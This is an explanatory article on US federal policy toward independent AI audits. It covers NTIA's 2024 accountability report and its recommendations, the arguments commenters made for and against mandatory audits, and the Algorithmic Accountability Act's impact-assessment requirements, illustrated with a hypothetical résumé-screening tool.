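# US federal positions on independent AI audits since the NTIA report of 2024

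## What NTIA meant by an independent audit

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has the legal role of advising the President on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband, radio spectrum and the internet. In April 2023, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) opened a public consultation on how to give outsiders reliable evidence, or "assurance", that AI systems are lawful, safe and effective. The agency received more than 1,440 comments and published its conclusions in March 2024. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) described independent audits and evaluations as central to any arrangement for holding AI companies to account.

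NTIA cannot issue binding rules on AI, so its report was advice for others to carry out. Congress can pass a law that requires audits, and it controls funding for testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another agency in the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Sector regulators already have binding powers in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some AI systems as medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false claims about what an algorithm does. NTIA therefore repeatedly urged agencies to use "existing and/or new authorities". Some could require evaluations under existing laws, while others would need Congress to act first. NTIA itself promised to work with companies on accountability structures and with the rest of government in support of the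 recommendations.

### Audits and their neighbours

NTIA used *evaluation* to mean any examination of an AI system or the organisation behind it, and called an evaluation independent when an outside party did it. Goodman defines an *audit* more narrowly, as an evaluation of performance or process "against transparent criteria". NTIA reserved the word for independent work, although companies often speak of auditing themselves.

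| Practice | Who does it | Against what | With what access | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside examiner | Stated criteria, or the company's own claims | Anything from public use of the system to its code, data and records | Regulators, customers, the public |
| Red-teaming | Dedicated testers who act as adversaries, from inside or outside the company | No fixed list; they hunt for flaws and ways to misuse the system | Often a controlled setting, with the developer's help | The developer first; others if the testers are free to publish |
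| Certification | An independent body | Criteria fixed in advance, which the system meets or fails | Whatever the evaluation behind the certificate needs | Buyers and regulators |
| Impact assessment | Usually the company that builds or uses the system | The system's likely and actual effects on people | Full internal access | The company's managers; often nobody else |

Evaluations, self-assessments, audits, certification and licensing overlap in practice. A certificate has to be based on an evaluation, and auditors often start by checking the company's own assessment. If a government requires certification before an AI system can be released, the certificate is in effect a licence.

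Auditors also have older terms for the examiner's relationship to the organisation being examined. In a first-party audit the organisation examines itself, in a second-party audit it hires a contractor to do so, and in a third-party audit the examiner is an outsider. NTIA acknowledged all three in its consultation but treated only third-party work as independent in its report. The company being examined may also pay the outsider, which makes the distinction between second-party and third-party audits less clear. The research institute Data & Society raised this with NTIA and proposed funding the work from other sources.

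The scope of an audit also matters. If a vendor advertises that its software for ranking job applicants is equally accurate for men and women, an auditor can test that claim and nothing else. NTIA saw two advantages in audits of this kind. They lend themselves to a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. The drawback is that the vendor chooses what is tested, so it can make the audit easier to pass by claiming less.

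An auditor can instead apply external criteria, regardless of what the vendor has claimed. Such an audit may be narrow, such as a test for unlawful discrimination, or it may cover the whole system and how it is managed. According to Goodman, NTIA wanted a full audit to check the company's claims and whether the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level for everyone the system affects. The auditor would also examine the origin and quality of the data, the company's internal controls (including whether the system is reviewed by someone with real authority who did not help build it), and how well the company has documented the system and explained it to the people concerned.

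How much an auditor can find out depends on access. In its consultation, NTIA described a range from "black box" audits, which outsiders run without the company's help, for example by putting thousands of questions to a public chatbot and studying the answers, to "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and opens its models and processes. How much access an audit needs depends on the question. For unlawful discrimination, Goodman notes, a record of the system's inputs and outputs may be enough, but even that can require the company's cooperation, since a bank, for example, holds the records of its own loan applications and decisions. For dangerous uses of a large language model, the research nonprofit ARC told NTIA that auditors should be able to do whatever a thief could do after stealing the model's architecture and parameters. As an example of close supervision, ARC cited the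 Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

Deep access also carries risks. Researchers risk lawsuits for copying data or breaking terms of service. Companies may lose trade secrets or reveal the controls that prevent misuse, and a check for bias in lending can expose applicants' personal records to outsiders. Goodman considers mostly practical remedies: vetting the researchers, giving them access through a software interface that the company can monitor, and using tools that protect privacy. Several commenters also wanted a legal safe harbour for research done in good faith.

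### The accountability chain

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), the summary for general readers, places evaluation in the middle of what NTIA called the AI accountability chain. In this chain, information about a system supports independent evaluations, which feed into consequences for the company responsible.

The first link has three parts. Documentation is the developer's record of design choices, training data and test results. Disclosure passes some of that record to other people, perhaps as a short "nutrition label" for the system. Access lets an outsider examine the system itself. In the second link, evaluators use all this to judge whether the system does what its developer claims or meets some other standard. In the third link, someone faces consequences because of that judgement, through liability, regulation or the market.

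Liability lets an injured person sue, but someone who loses a job to a biased ranking tool may not know that the employer used one or be able to prove what it did. An audit can supply the missing evidence. Regulators have a similar problem with opaque systems, and better evaluations would make enforcement easier. In 2015, for example, the FTC acted against the sellers of phone apps that claimed to detect melanoma from photographs of moles. Market pressure comes from buyers, and Goodman points to Energy Star, the federal label that lets shoppers pick out efficient appliances, as a model for certifying trustworthy AI.

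The chain explains why NTIA did not think disclosure was enough. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives the example of a policy that has companies disclose details of their training data, the limits on a system's performance and the characteristics of the model. Whether that achieves anything depends on liability law, on regulation, and on whether customers can use the information when they choose what to buy. If the vendor of the ranking software publishes a notice that the software is less accurate for older applicants, a rejected applicant will probably never see it, and the employer cannot compare the accuracy figure with a rival's if the rival publishes none. The vendor faces no consequences until someone who can check the figure and someone with the power to act on it take an interest. Generally Intelligent, an AI company, warned NTIA that disclosure rules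 without consequences could serve as a "decoy".

The same objection applies to audits. In a 2023 article, Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to make a system look better or safer than it is. An audit without consequences is only a more expensive form of disclosure, so the value of audits depends heavily on the third link, consequences, which NTIA developed least. It considered how AI liability should work to be largely beyond the report's scope and declined to comment on the precise structure of enforcement.

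### The eight recommendations

NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) fall into three groups.

- **Guidance.** Federal agencies should work with stakeholders on (1) guidelines for audits and auditors, (2) standard disclosures and access, and (3) the application of liability rules to AI.
- **Support.** They should invest in (4) people and tools for evaluation and (5) research on testing.
- **Regulatory requirements.** They should (6) require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, (7) strengthen the government's capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors, and (8) set conditions for government suppliers, contractors and grantees.

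NTIA's first recommendation was for government and stakeholders to settle the basics of what an audit covers and how an auditor conducts it. It expected this work to include auditor certifications and a way for regulators to recognise good methods. Some guidelines would apply to every field and others to a single one. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, told reporters that high risk would look different from one sector to the next (Axios, 2024). At a minimum, an auditor should be able to check a company's claims about fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. NTIA added that audits do not make government inspection less important.

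Much of NTIA's fourth recommendation concerns what evaluators need besides guidelines: test datasets, computing power, support for independent red-teaming, and appropriate access to AI systems. NTIA asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, and to establish a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers. It also wanted the government to hire people who could conduct and review evaluations. Anthropic, an AI developer, had told the agency that red-teaming talent was concentrated inside private laboratories, which left fewer people to examine those laboratories from outside.

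NTIA proposed the registry in its seventh recommendation, as one of several tasks for a central government body. It would list "disclosable" audits, and other registries would list high-risk systems and incidents. NTIA did not define "disclosable", though the definition would determine which audits the registry includes. One group of commenters had proposed letting the public see audit reports on request. NTIA agreed that a registry would help, but worried that a published audit might show attackers where a system is weak.

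NTIA's contracting recommendation is the one the government could apply through its own spending. Suppliers and grantees would have to adopt "sound AI governance and assurance practices" for the AI they use in federal work, and NTIA suggested that agencies favour those who offer documentation, access and freedom to evaluate. It did not ask that every contractor have an outside audit. The summary version of the recommendation refers to sound *internal* assurance, which a company could provide by assessing itself.

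### The comparison with financial audits

Davidson used accounting to explain independent audits, predicting that audits would have a role in AI as they do in finance. His remarks appear in the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*.

The audit of a listed American company relies on two sets of rules. Accounting standards govern how the company states its figures. A private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises them as authoritative. Auditing standards govern how the outside accountant checks the figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, sets these standards. It also registers and inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC supervises all of the board's work. The company's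 managers certify claims about the figures and the controls behind them, and the auditor tests those claims. Goodman judges that the arrangement has worked relatively well, though it has its critics.

In 2024, AI had outside examiners, and a few firms already sold algorithm audits. There were also claims to check, since developers were advertising their systems and publishing documents about them. But no generally accepted standards specified what a developer must state about a model and in what form, or how an auditor should test the statement. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which recommended financial reporting to NTIA as the "gold standard", also warned that the word "audit" conveys little without such standards. Readers cannot otherwise tell how much work the auditor did or how much confidence the result deserves.

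Some of the missing criteria would be developed in time, but others depend on value judgments, and there the analogy with accounting is weakest. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before it counts as biased. Technical standards bodies are reluctant to settle such questions, and may specify how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level. AI audits may be more like the environmental, social and governance reports that many companies publish. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* uses those reports to caution that evaluations that weigh many factors under a variety of standards may not immediately produce results that anyone can compare or act on.

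AI auditing also lacked a licensed profession. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, told NTIA that AI auditors should have licences, a code of ethics and outside checks on their quality. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, also wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance, and thought audits should therefore keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That is sensible for an auditor who might be sued, but it favours narrow audits of claims over the broad examination NTIA hoped for. Standards bodies were only beginning to set up certification for AI auditors. Goodman notes that the comments included the idea of an oversight board like the one for accountants, but NTIA did not include one in its eight recommendations.

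Requiring auditors to be independent could limit their supply. Some commenters wanted to use the definition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that governs financial auditors. Under the European Union's rules for auditing large online platforms, independence depends partly on what other services the auditor sold to the platform in the previous 12 months. But the research group GovAI thought that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models, and a strict rule would disqualify some of them. A loose rule would allow more auditors, but their findings would be less credible. Goodman acknowledges the dilemma and hopes that certification programmes will ease it. Until then, NTIA thought that auditors who work without agreed standards should disclose their methods and their criteria for independence, so that other people can evaluate the auditors.

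## Whether audits should be mandatory

Most of the arguments about mandatory audits that NTIA weighed in its 2024 report came from its 2023 consultation. In its notice (Federal Register, 2023), NTIA invited comments on both self-regulation and regulation by 12 June 2023. The notice's 34 questions covered, among other things, what audits are for, what they cost and who should pay, and whether accountability rules might hold back American developers. Goodman counts about 1,250 comments from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry, including trade associations, sent about 48% of the organisational comments, advocacy groups about 37%, and universities and other research bodies about 15%.

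The respondents chose whether to comment, so their comments show which arguments people were making and who made them, but not how common each view was. About 47% of the individuals, or nearly 600 people, raised a different issue, objecting to the use of copyrighted work to train generative AI. Counting organisations would not be a good measure of opinion either, since Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, sent one letter, just as a start-up might.

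NTIA did not count the commenters for and against mandatory audits, so the balance of opinion is unknown. It did give figures for some other views (more than 90% of the organisations mentioned data protection and privacy). Goodman reports that "many" commenters insisted on mandatory measures, "others" thought voluntary commitments would suffice, and "plenty" were in between. Imbue, an AI company that had sent in a comment itself, analysed more than 1,450 submissions in *Where are the good policy ideas?* and judged many of the ideas unlikely to work and rarely matched to the harms they ought to prevent.

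### The case for compulsion

Supporters of a mandate argued that companies have little reason to commission a rigorous outside audit, which costs money and may turn up something embarrassing. Protofect, one of the commenters Goodman quotes, saw few incentives for outside audits unless the law or a company's clients demanded them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thought a mechanism had to affect what developers care about most, and concluded that "voluntary measures are insufficient".

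Supporters of a mandate did not trust companies' assessments of themselves. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, told NTIA that a certificate generally shows only that the developer followed the guidelines it promised to follow, which the company or its industry has usually written. IEEE, the engineers' association, saw a clear conflict of interest in letting developers certify their own software. Imbue, then called Generally Intelligent, applied the same reasoning to rulemaking and warned the government not to defer to industry on AI policy.

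Another premise is that the burden of proof falls on the people who design and deploy AI. According to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), they must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective. An audit is one way to do so. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argued in its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) that accountability practices, including audits, have no meaningful impact without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

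These premises support a legal duty and a check by someone other than the company, but a government inspector would satisfy them as well as a private auditor would. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) came closest to giving a reason to prefer private auditors. It told NTIA that the lack of laws requiring standards, reporting and audits was an obstacle to accountability, and contrasted AI with finance, where federal rules support an auditing profession. PwC sells assurance services and would gain from a similar market for AI audits, though that does not make the comparison wrong.

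### The case for voluntary audits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, had "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit. It argued that companies already have strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid harm, and that many existing laws apply to AI. It also said that audit methods still needed research and standardisation, and that there were not enough practitioners. It feared that prescriptive rules would not keep up with the technology, and preferred NIST's voluntary framework, which companies can adapt to their circumstances.

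The premises about reputation and existing law are the weakest because both depend on someone discovering the harm, which the people harmed by an opaque system often cannot do.

Business Roundtable wanted the government to encourage companies to have internal teams assess their systems, and opposed uniform requirements for third-party assessments. The Developers Alliance, which represents software developers, also thought companies should assess the risk themselves. A company would then decide whether its system was risky enough to need checking and who should check it. Goodman also lists the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, among those who thought voluntary commitments would be enough. The Consumer Technology Association also wanted accountability measures to increase with risk.

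Some opponents objected mainly to the timing. TechNet, another trade group, called mandatory third-party audits premature. The HR Policy Association, which speaks for large employers' personnel departments, opposed them "at this time" because there were no mature standards for judging bias in hiring software. It also feared that audits would be burdensome and might infringe intellectual property. Good standards would remove the first of these objections, but the Developers Alliance would still object because it wanted accountability measures to be voluntary in principle.

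### What the commenters wanted the law to require

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on mandatory audits than NTIA suggested by citing OpenAI on the voluntary side and Anthropic on the mandatory side. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) offered voluntary commitments on testing and other matters "even before new laws are fully implemented", so the company expected legislation to follow. It also supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Needing a licence to build a model is a heavier obligation than having to get it audited. OpenAI said it was still unclear how to choose outside assessors and what to assess models against. By 2026 it supported a federal audit requirement.

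Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed a mandate in stages. Companies would first have to disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not necessarily to the public. Meanwhile, government would fund research to establish a risk threshold, and every model would then have to be evaluated against it. A developer could release a model below the threshold after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted red-teaming by outsiders to become a condition of releasing advanced models, but only once good testing services existed.

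BSA, a trade group for software companies, wanted the law to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers of high-risk systems. It opposed making the results public because it thought companies would then look less hard for problems. Even the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to require developers to give customers adequate instructions for using a system responsibly.

| Commenter | What it wanted the law to require | Would an outsider examine the system? |
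|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Audits | Yes |
| CAIDP | Impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life | Yes |
| GovAI | Audits of foundation models (general-purpose models) and their developers' governance, before and after release | Yes |
| Anthropic | Disclosure of evaluations; later, outside red-teaming before release | Yes, for the red-teaming |
| Data & Society | An AI accountability framework | Depends on the framework |
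| PwC | Disclosure of any third-party assurance, or an explanation that there was none | Only if the company chose it |
| BSA | Impact assessments of high-risk systems | No |
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future models | Not necessarily |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Adequate instructions from developers to customers | No |

PwC's rule would let a company state that nobody had audited its system and keep selling it. Customers might press for an audit, but the law would not require one. Goodman cites six sources for the view that accountability should be mandatory, but cites only the AFL-CIO as advocating mandatory audits specifically. Support for "mandatory accountability" in the comments is therefore not a measure of support for mandatory audits.

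The law firm DLA Piper took a middle position, favouring mandatory mechanisms "where risks demand it" and voluntary incentives elsewhere. It thought companies should usually build AI assessments into their existing accountability structures. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) likewise wanted several overlapping mechanisms. Requiring audits only where risks demand them is sensible because it exempts systems such as spam filters, but someone still has to decide which risks qualify.

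Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made a different criticism in their Zero Trust AI Governance framework of August 2023, two months after the consultation closed. The three advocacy groups wanted binding rules but distrusted any system that relies mainly on audits, especially those that companies carry out themselves or buy from contractors. They argued that large companies can absorb the work and influence how auditors do it, while small competitors struggle with the burden and regulators lose some of their ability to enforce the law. The groups wanted to require companies to prove that their AI products were not harmful.

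Goodman quotes the framework's attack on voluntary compliance to support required independent evaluations. The quotation fairly supports compulsion, but the same passage describes reliance on auditing as part of the problem. The groups did not reject audits altogether. In June, EPIC (2023) had welcomed NTIA's interest in audits and impact assessments and had asked for specific disclosures to be mandatory. Their criticism applies most strongly to a law that requires only an audit.

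### Objections to a mandate

Commenters on both sides agreed that standards were missing. BSA warned that auditors would measure against different benchmarks, so the quality of audits would vary widely. One reply is that some audits can begin without a common standard, since an auditor can test a vendor's own claims. Lawmakers had also begun to require testing. The Federal Register notice mentions a 2021 Colorado law that requires insurers to test their algorithms for bias and demonstrate their methods, although the insurers do the testing themselves. Waiting for standards also takes time. Goodman notes that the main international standards bodies usually need about three years to get from proposal to published standard, and AI could change a great deal in that time. These replies work for narrow audits, but a mandatory audit of everything about a system, without agreed criteria, would leave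 each auditor to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The shortage of auditors was harder to dispute. The International Association of Privacy Professionals saw a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Databricks, a data and AI company, thought the market could not yet support mandatory third-party audits. NTIA replied that visible demand would persuade students that AI assurance was a real career, and that government could help by funding training and research. Building that workforce takes years, which favours a gradual start. Anthropic suggested that a central body such as NIST, or outside researchers using a software interface, could do the red-teaming. Either option would let testing start before a large private auditing profession existed.

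The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit or assessment at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, without giving a source. It expected vendors to pass the cost on to customers, and thought that some start-ups would merge with larger companies or never enter the market. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both may be right, since a sum that hardly matters to the developer of a large language model could bankrupt a company with five employees. Protofect suggested tiers of auditing to reduce the burden. Goodman also suggests shared standards, the reuse of companies' internal assessments, and help with compliance from government or trade associations. None of these commenters gave figures on how many small firms a mandate would drive out of the market.

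Even some supporters of a mandate worried about trade secrets. Anthropic warned that leaks from audits could intensify the race between developers or with hostile states. It proposed giving auditors only the information they need to verify a particular property, and requiring them to follow security practices suited to the risk. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, proposed "structured transparency", in which an auditor runs specific queries on a company's data without receiving the data itself. An auditor could find out, for example, how often a ranking tool places women in the top tenth of applicants without seeing anyone's application. However, the auditor may miss a problem that nobody thought to check for. This matters most in audits of advanced models for dangerous capabilities, for which ARC had told NTIA that auditors needed very deep access.

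A mandate could worsen capture, in which auditors serve the interests of the companies they audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that AI companies may prefer auditors who do a superficial job. If the law requires an audit but lets the company choose and pay the auditor, it guarantees auditors business without rewarding rigour. Commenters proposed several remedies besides separate funding for audits. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested that a federal agency buying an AI tool should hire an independent evaluator at the same time, so that the agency would pay for the evaluation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University wanted "revolving door" rules to keep auditors from working in the industry for a number of years. NTIA wanted government to build its own capacity to evaluate systems, partly as a backstop when private auditors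 fall short. The congressional bills of 2026 try to secure independence in other ways.

### NTIA's answer

NTIA favoured mandatory audits for some systems. Its sixth recommendation urged federal agencies to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems, under existing powers or new ones. NTIA said that for some systems this work should begin before release and continue afterwards, as already happens in some sectors. It also wanted further thought about whether developers of certain high-risk systems should have to substantiate their claims before release.

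Goodman sees strong arguments for mandatory audits of systems that pose a high risk to rights or safety, but concedes that auditing them all may not yet be feasible because auditing and its standards are immature. Requirements might therefore need to start later. NTIA also expected pressure, such as that from a legal requirement, to speed up the growth of auditing. Many business groups cited the lack of standards and auditors as a reason to oppose any mandate, whereas NTIA saw it as a reason to phase one in. NTIA's position is plausible, given the history of financial auditing, but the agency set no date for the requirements to begin and no test for when auditing would be mature enough.

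NTIA's wording also varies in strength. In its discussion of evaluations, the agency recommends mandatory audits for "designated high-risk" systems wherever regulators have the authority. The recommendation itself is weaker, calling for mandatory audits "as needed" and adding that high-risk systems should "in some circumstances" face mandatory evaluation, certification or both. Since NTIA counts red-teaming as evaluation, an agency could follow the recommendation without requiring an audit.

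An agency applying the recommendation to software that ranks job applicants would have to decide whether the software is high-risk. It might be, because it affects people's livelihoods, but NTIA provided no list of high-risk systems. NTIA proposed "holistic assessments" of how and where a system is used. It also praised a draft White House approach to federal agencies' own AI, which presumes that certain uses affect rights or safety but allows exemptions. That approach is harder to apply to a foundation model because thousands of companies may use the model for different purposes.

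It is also unclear whether an auditor should examine the vendor or the employer. NTIA thought that developers and deployers should share responsibility. Goodman notes that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, had asked regulators to concentrate on the companies that deploy algorithms. *Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (Omaar, 2023) set out the center's views during the consultation.

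Several agencies could oversee audits of hiring software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work and has published guidance on hiring algorithms, while the FTC can act against a vendor's false claims. NTIA did not say which agencies already had the power to require evaluations and which would need new legislation. It also set no standard for passing. It wanted criteria that emerge from "broad stakeholder inquiry" and did not specify how large a difference in the software's treatment of men and women would be unacceptable.

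Some of this vagueness was deliberate, because NTIA favoured regulation by sector, and a regulator of medical devices needs different criteria from a regulator of employers. But under "as needed", an agency could also never require an audit and justify this by saying that none was needed.

When NTIA published the report on 27 March 2024, Axios presented it as a call for audits of high-risk AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation criticised the report the same day in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). Omaar argued that American businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers, and that the report's focus on regulation would divert the money to "auditors and lawyers". Omaar also argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology.

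The criticism fits the sixth recommendation better than the report as a whole, since five of NTIA's eight recommendations concern guidance and support. Omaar also assumed that companies would pay for audits by hiring fewer engineers, but did not estimate how many fewer. NTIA, by contrast, had said that good evaluations could help AI development. Goodman cites the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who told a House committee in 2023 that "brakes help you drive faster". Neither the analogy nor Omaar's prediction is evidence of whether mandatory audits speed up or slow down businesses' adoption of AI.

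## Company impact assessments and the voluntary NIST framework

Neither the Algorithmic Accountability Act nor NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would require independent audits, though both are often treated as audit policy. The Act, a bill that its sponsors have introduced four times since 2019, would make large companies do their own assessments of the effects of software they use for important decisions. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511* (2025), a page that tracks the House version, nevertheless has the headline "Algorithms decide who gets hired and housed — this bill audits them". The NIST framework, published in January 2023, gives organisations voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

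### Four versions of the bill

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the first version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. According to IAPP's *US lawmakers introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, it would have applied to data brokers and to companies with annual revenue above $50 million or data on at least a million people or devices. Companies would have had to describe each "high-risk" system, weigh its costs against its benefits, assess the risks of biased decisions and lost privacy, and explain how they planned to reduce those risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI*. They would also have had to consult outsiders, including independent auditors, where reasonably possible, but could have chosen whether to publish their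 assessments.

The sponsors rewrote the bill in February 2022. They replaced the high-risk category with a list of "critical decisions", added summary reports to the FTC and a public repository, and provided for more FTC staff. Wyden and Clarke reintroduced it in September 2023 as S. 2892 and H.R. 5628 (Akin, *Democratic Lawmakers Reintroduce Bicameral Algorithmic Accountability Bill*, 2023). The 2025 Senate bill has the same definitions, size thresholds and consultation clause as the 2023 Senate text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). Most of the present bill therefore dates from 2022, and no version requires a company to hire an auditor.

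Wyden introduced S. 2164 on 25 June 2025 with seven other Democrats, and Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 on 19 September. Neither bill has left committee. LegiScan's tracking page for the Senate bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), listed no action after the referral to the Commerce Committee as of early September 2026. LegiScan likewise listed only the referral to Energy and Commerce for the House bill, which had 31 sponsors, none of them Republicans. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

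### What the 2025 bill would require

The Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers two groups of companies. The first consists of companies that use software to make critical decisions and have more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices that they use for such systems. Companies controlled by one that qualifies are also covered. The second group consists mainly of vendors with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value that sell systems they expect companies in the first group to use for critical decisions.

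Under the bill, a critical decision is one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing or legal services, or on their cost or terms. The FTC could add comparable areas. The bill applies only to companies within the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction, which excludes banks, so a mortgage company would have to assess its lending software but a bank using the same software would not.

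Companies would have to assess a system before they start using it and keep assessing it afterwards. The Senate bill lists 13 tasks, which include:

- comparing the new process with the one it replaces, including the old one's known failures;
- testing accuracy, both in trials and in real use, and measuring differences by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics;
- testing privacy protections and recording where the data came from;
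- checking whether people receive notice, can opt out and can appeal;
- identifying likely serious harms, trying to reduce them, and giving reasons for any left in place.

These requirements all apply "to the extent possible". A company that cannot complete a task must record why, and the FTC may accept incomplete reports. This flexibility is reasonable when, for example, an employer has no data on its applicants' disabilities, but it also gives a reluctant company an excuse that FTC staff would have to challenge.

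Under the bill, companies would send the FTC a summary report before launching a system and another every year. They would keep the full assessment for three years after they retire the system. The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents, but the bill would not give individuals a new right to sue. It would create a Bureau of Technology at the FTC with at least 50 staff and allow 25 more in enforcement. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

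The House bill follows the same plan but defines the software differently. The Senate version covers any computation that serves as a basis for a decision. According to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, the House version refers to a "covered algorithm", which uses machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques. A filter that rejects any résumé without the word "Excel" would fall under the Senate definition, but its maker could argue that it falls outside the House definition because a word search is not a similar technique.

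The Senate bill mentions outside auditors once, in its clause on consultation. The clause would require a company to consult its own staff and independent outsiders as far as possible, and it lists "independent auditing" as one of several ways to do so, along with participatory design and asking for feedback. A company could therefore comply without hiring an auditor, for example by asking an advocacy group for comments. If it hired an auditor, it would have to tell the FTC whom it consulted and whether they had a legal agreement. It would record the auditor's advice, and its reasons for rejecting any of it, in the full assessment, which it could keep to itself.

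### A résumé-screening tool under the bill

Suppose a retail chain with $2 billion in annual sales wants to buy software that scores résumés and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The chain is large enough for the bill to cover it, and the bill counts hiring as a critical decision. The chain would have to tell the vendor that it is a covered company. If the vendor has receipts of $12 million, the vendor would have to assess the product as well.

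Before the launch, the chain describes how its recruiters used to sort applications and what went wrong. It then tests the software on last year's applications. Suppose the software passes 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that federal employment agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The chain must record this gap and how it measured it. If it considers the gap a likely serious harm, it must try to reduce it. The bill sets no maximum gap, and the chain may launch the software with the gap if it documents its justification.

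The chain also chooses how to test the software. It might define success as agreement with its recruiters' past decisions, and then the software could score 92% by copying their prejudices. It might test applications from head office, where the gap is small, but not from the warehouses, where it is large. An honest company could make either choice by mistake. Its assessment would describe the method, and a careful reader at the FTC might notice the problem, but the bill does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the test.

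The chain then sends its first summary report and starts using the software. Different readers would see different parts of the result.

| What the chain has recorded | In the report to the FTC? | In the public repository? |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses software to screen applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Where the data came from | Yes | Yes, where possible |
| How it measured performance | Yes, with the results | Only the type of measure |
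| The gap between men and women | Yes | No |
| Likely serious harms and what it did about them | Yes | No |
| Reasons for leaving a harm in place | Not required | No |
| Outside advice that it rejected | Not required | No |
| The applications and the software itself | Not required | No |

A rejected applicant could look the chain up and learn that software had screened her application, and she might find a link to an appeals page if the chain had one. She would not learn the 30% and 21% figures, because the FTC's annual public report would contain only general trends and anonymised lessons. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce Two Opposing AI Bills* (2025) reported that company reports would go into a public database, but the Senate text provides for only "a limited subset" of their information.

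The bill preserves the FTC's other powers, so in an investigation the commission could demand a company's full assessment and the data behind it. The new Bureau of Technology could also help the FTC carry out audits. These would be inspections by a regulator, which would choose when to conduct them, and most companies would probably never have one.

### Arguments over company assessments

Clarke wants companies to examine their systems before people lose jobs or homes because of them. In her office's press release (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the bill a step towards correcting the "vast information imbalance" between individuals and the companies that use AI. The public repository would reduce that imbalance slightly. Mutale Nkonde of AI For the People went further, claiming that the bill would let the American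 people ensure that these systems work as intended and comply with the law, but the public would have far too little information to do that.

EPIC (2025) also endorsed the bill, as it has since 2019. In 2023, EPIC and two other groups criticised reliance on audits that companies carry out themselves or buy from contractors. The two positions are compatible as long as the bill is only one safeguard among several. In its endorsement, EPIC praised the bill's requirements for transparency and accountability and did not describe it as an audit law.

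There is also a good argument for letting the company assess its own software. It has the data, it knows how its managers really use the scores, and it can change the software before launch. BSA's worry that publication would make companies look less hard for problems applies here too, and the bill's limits on disclosure partly address it. The drawback is that outsiders have little to check. An independent audit of a sample of assessments, with the details going only to the FTC, would reduce that problem without publishing trade secrets, but the bill does not provide for one.

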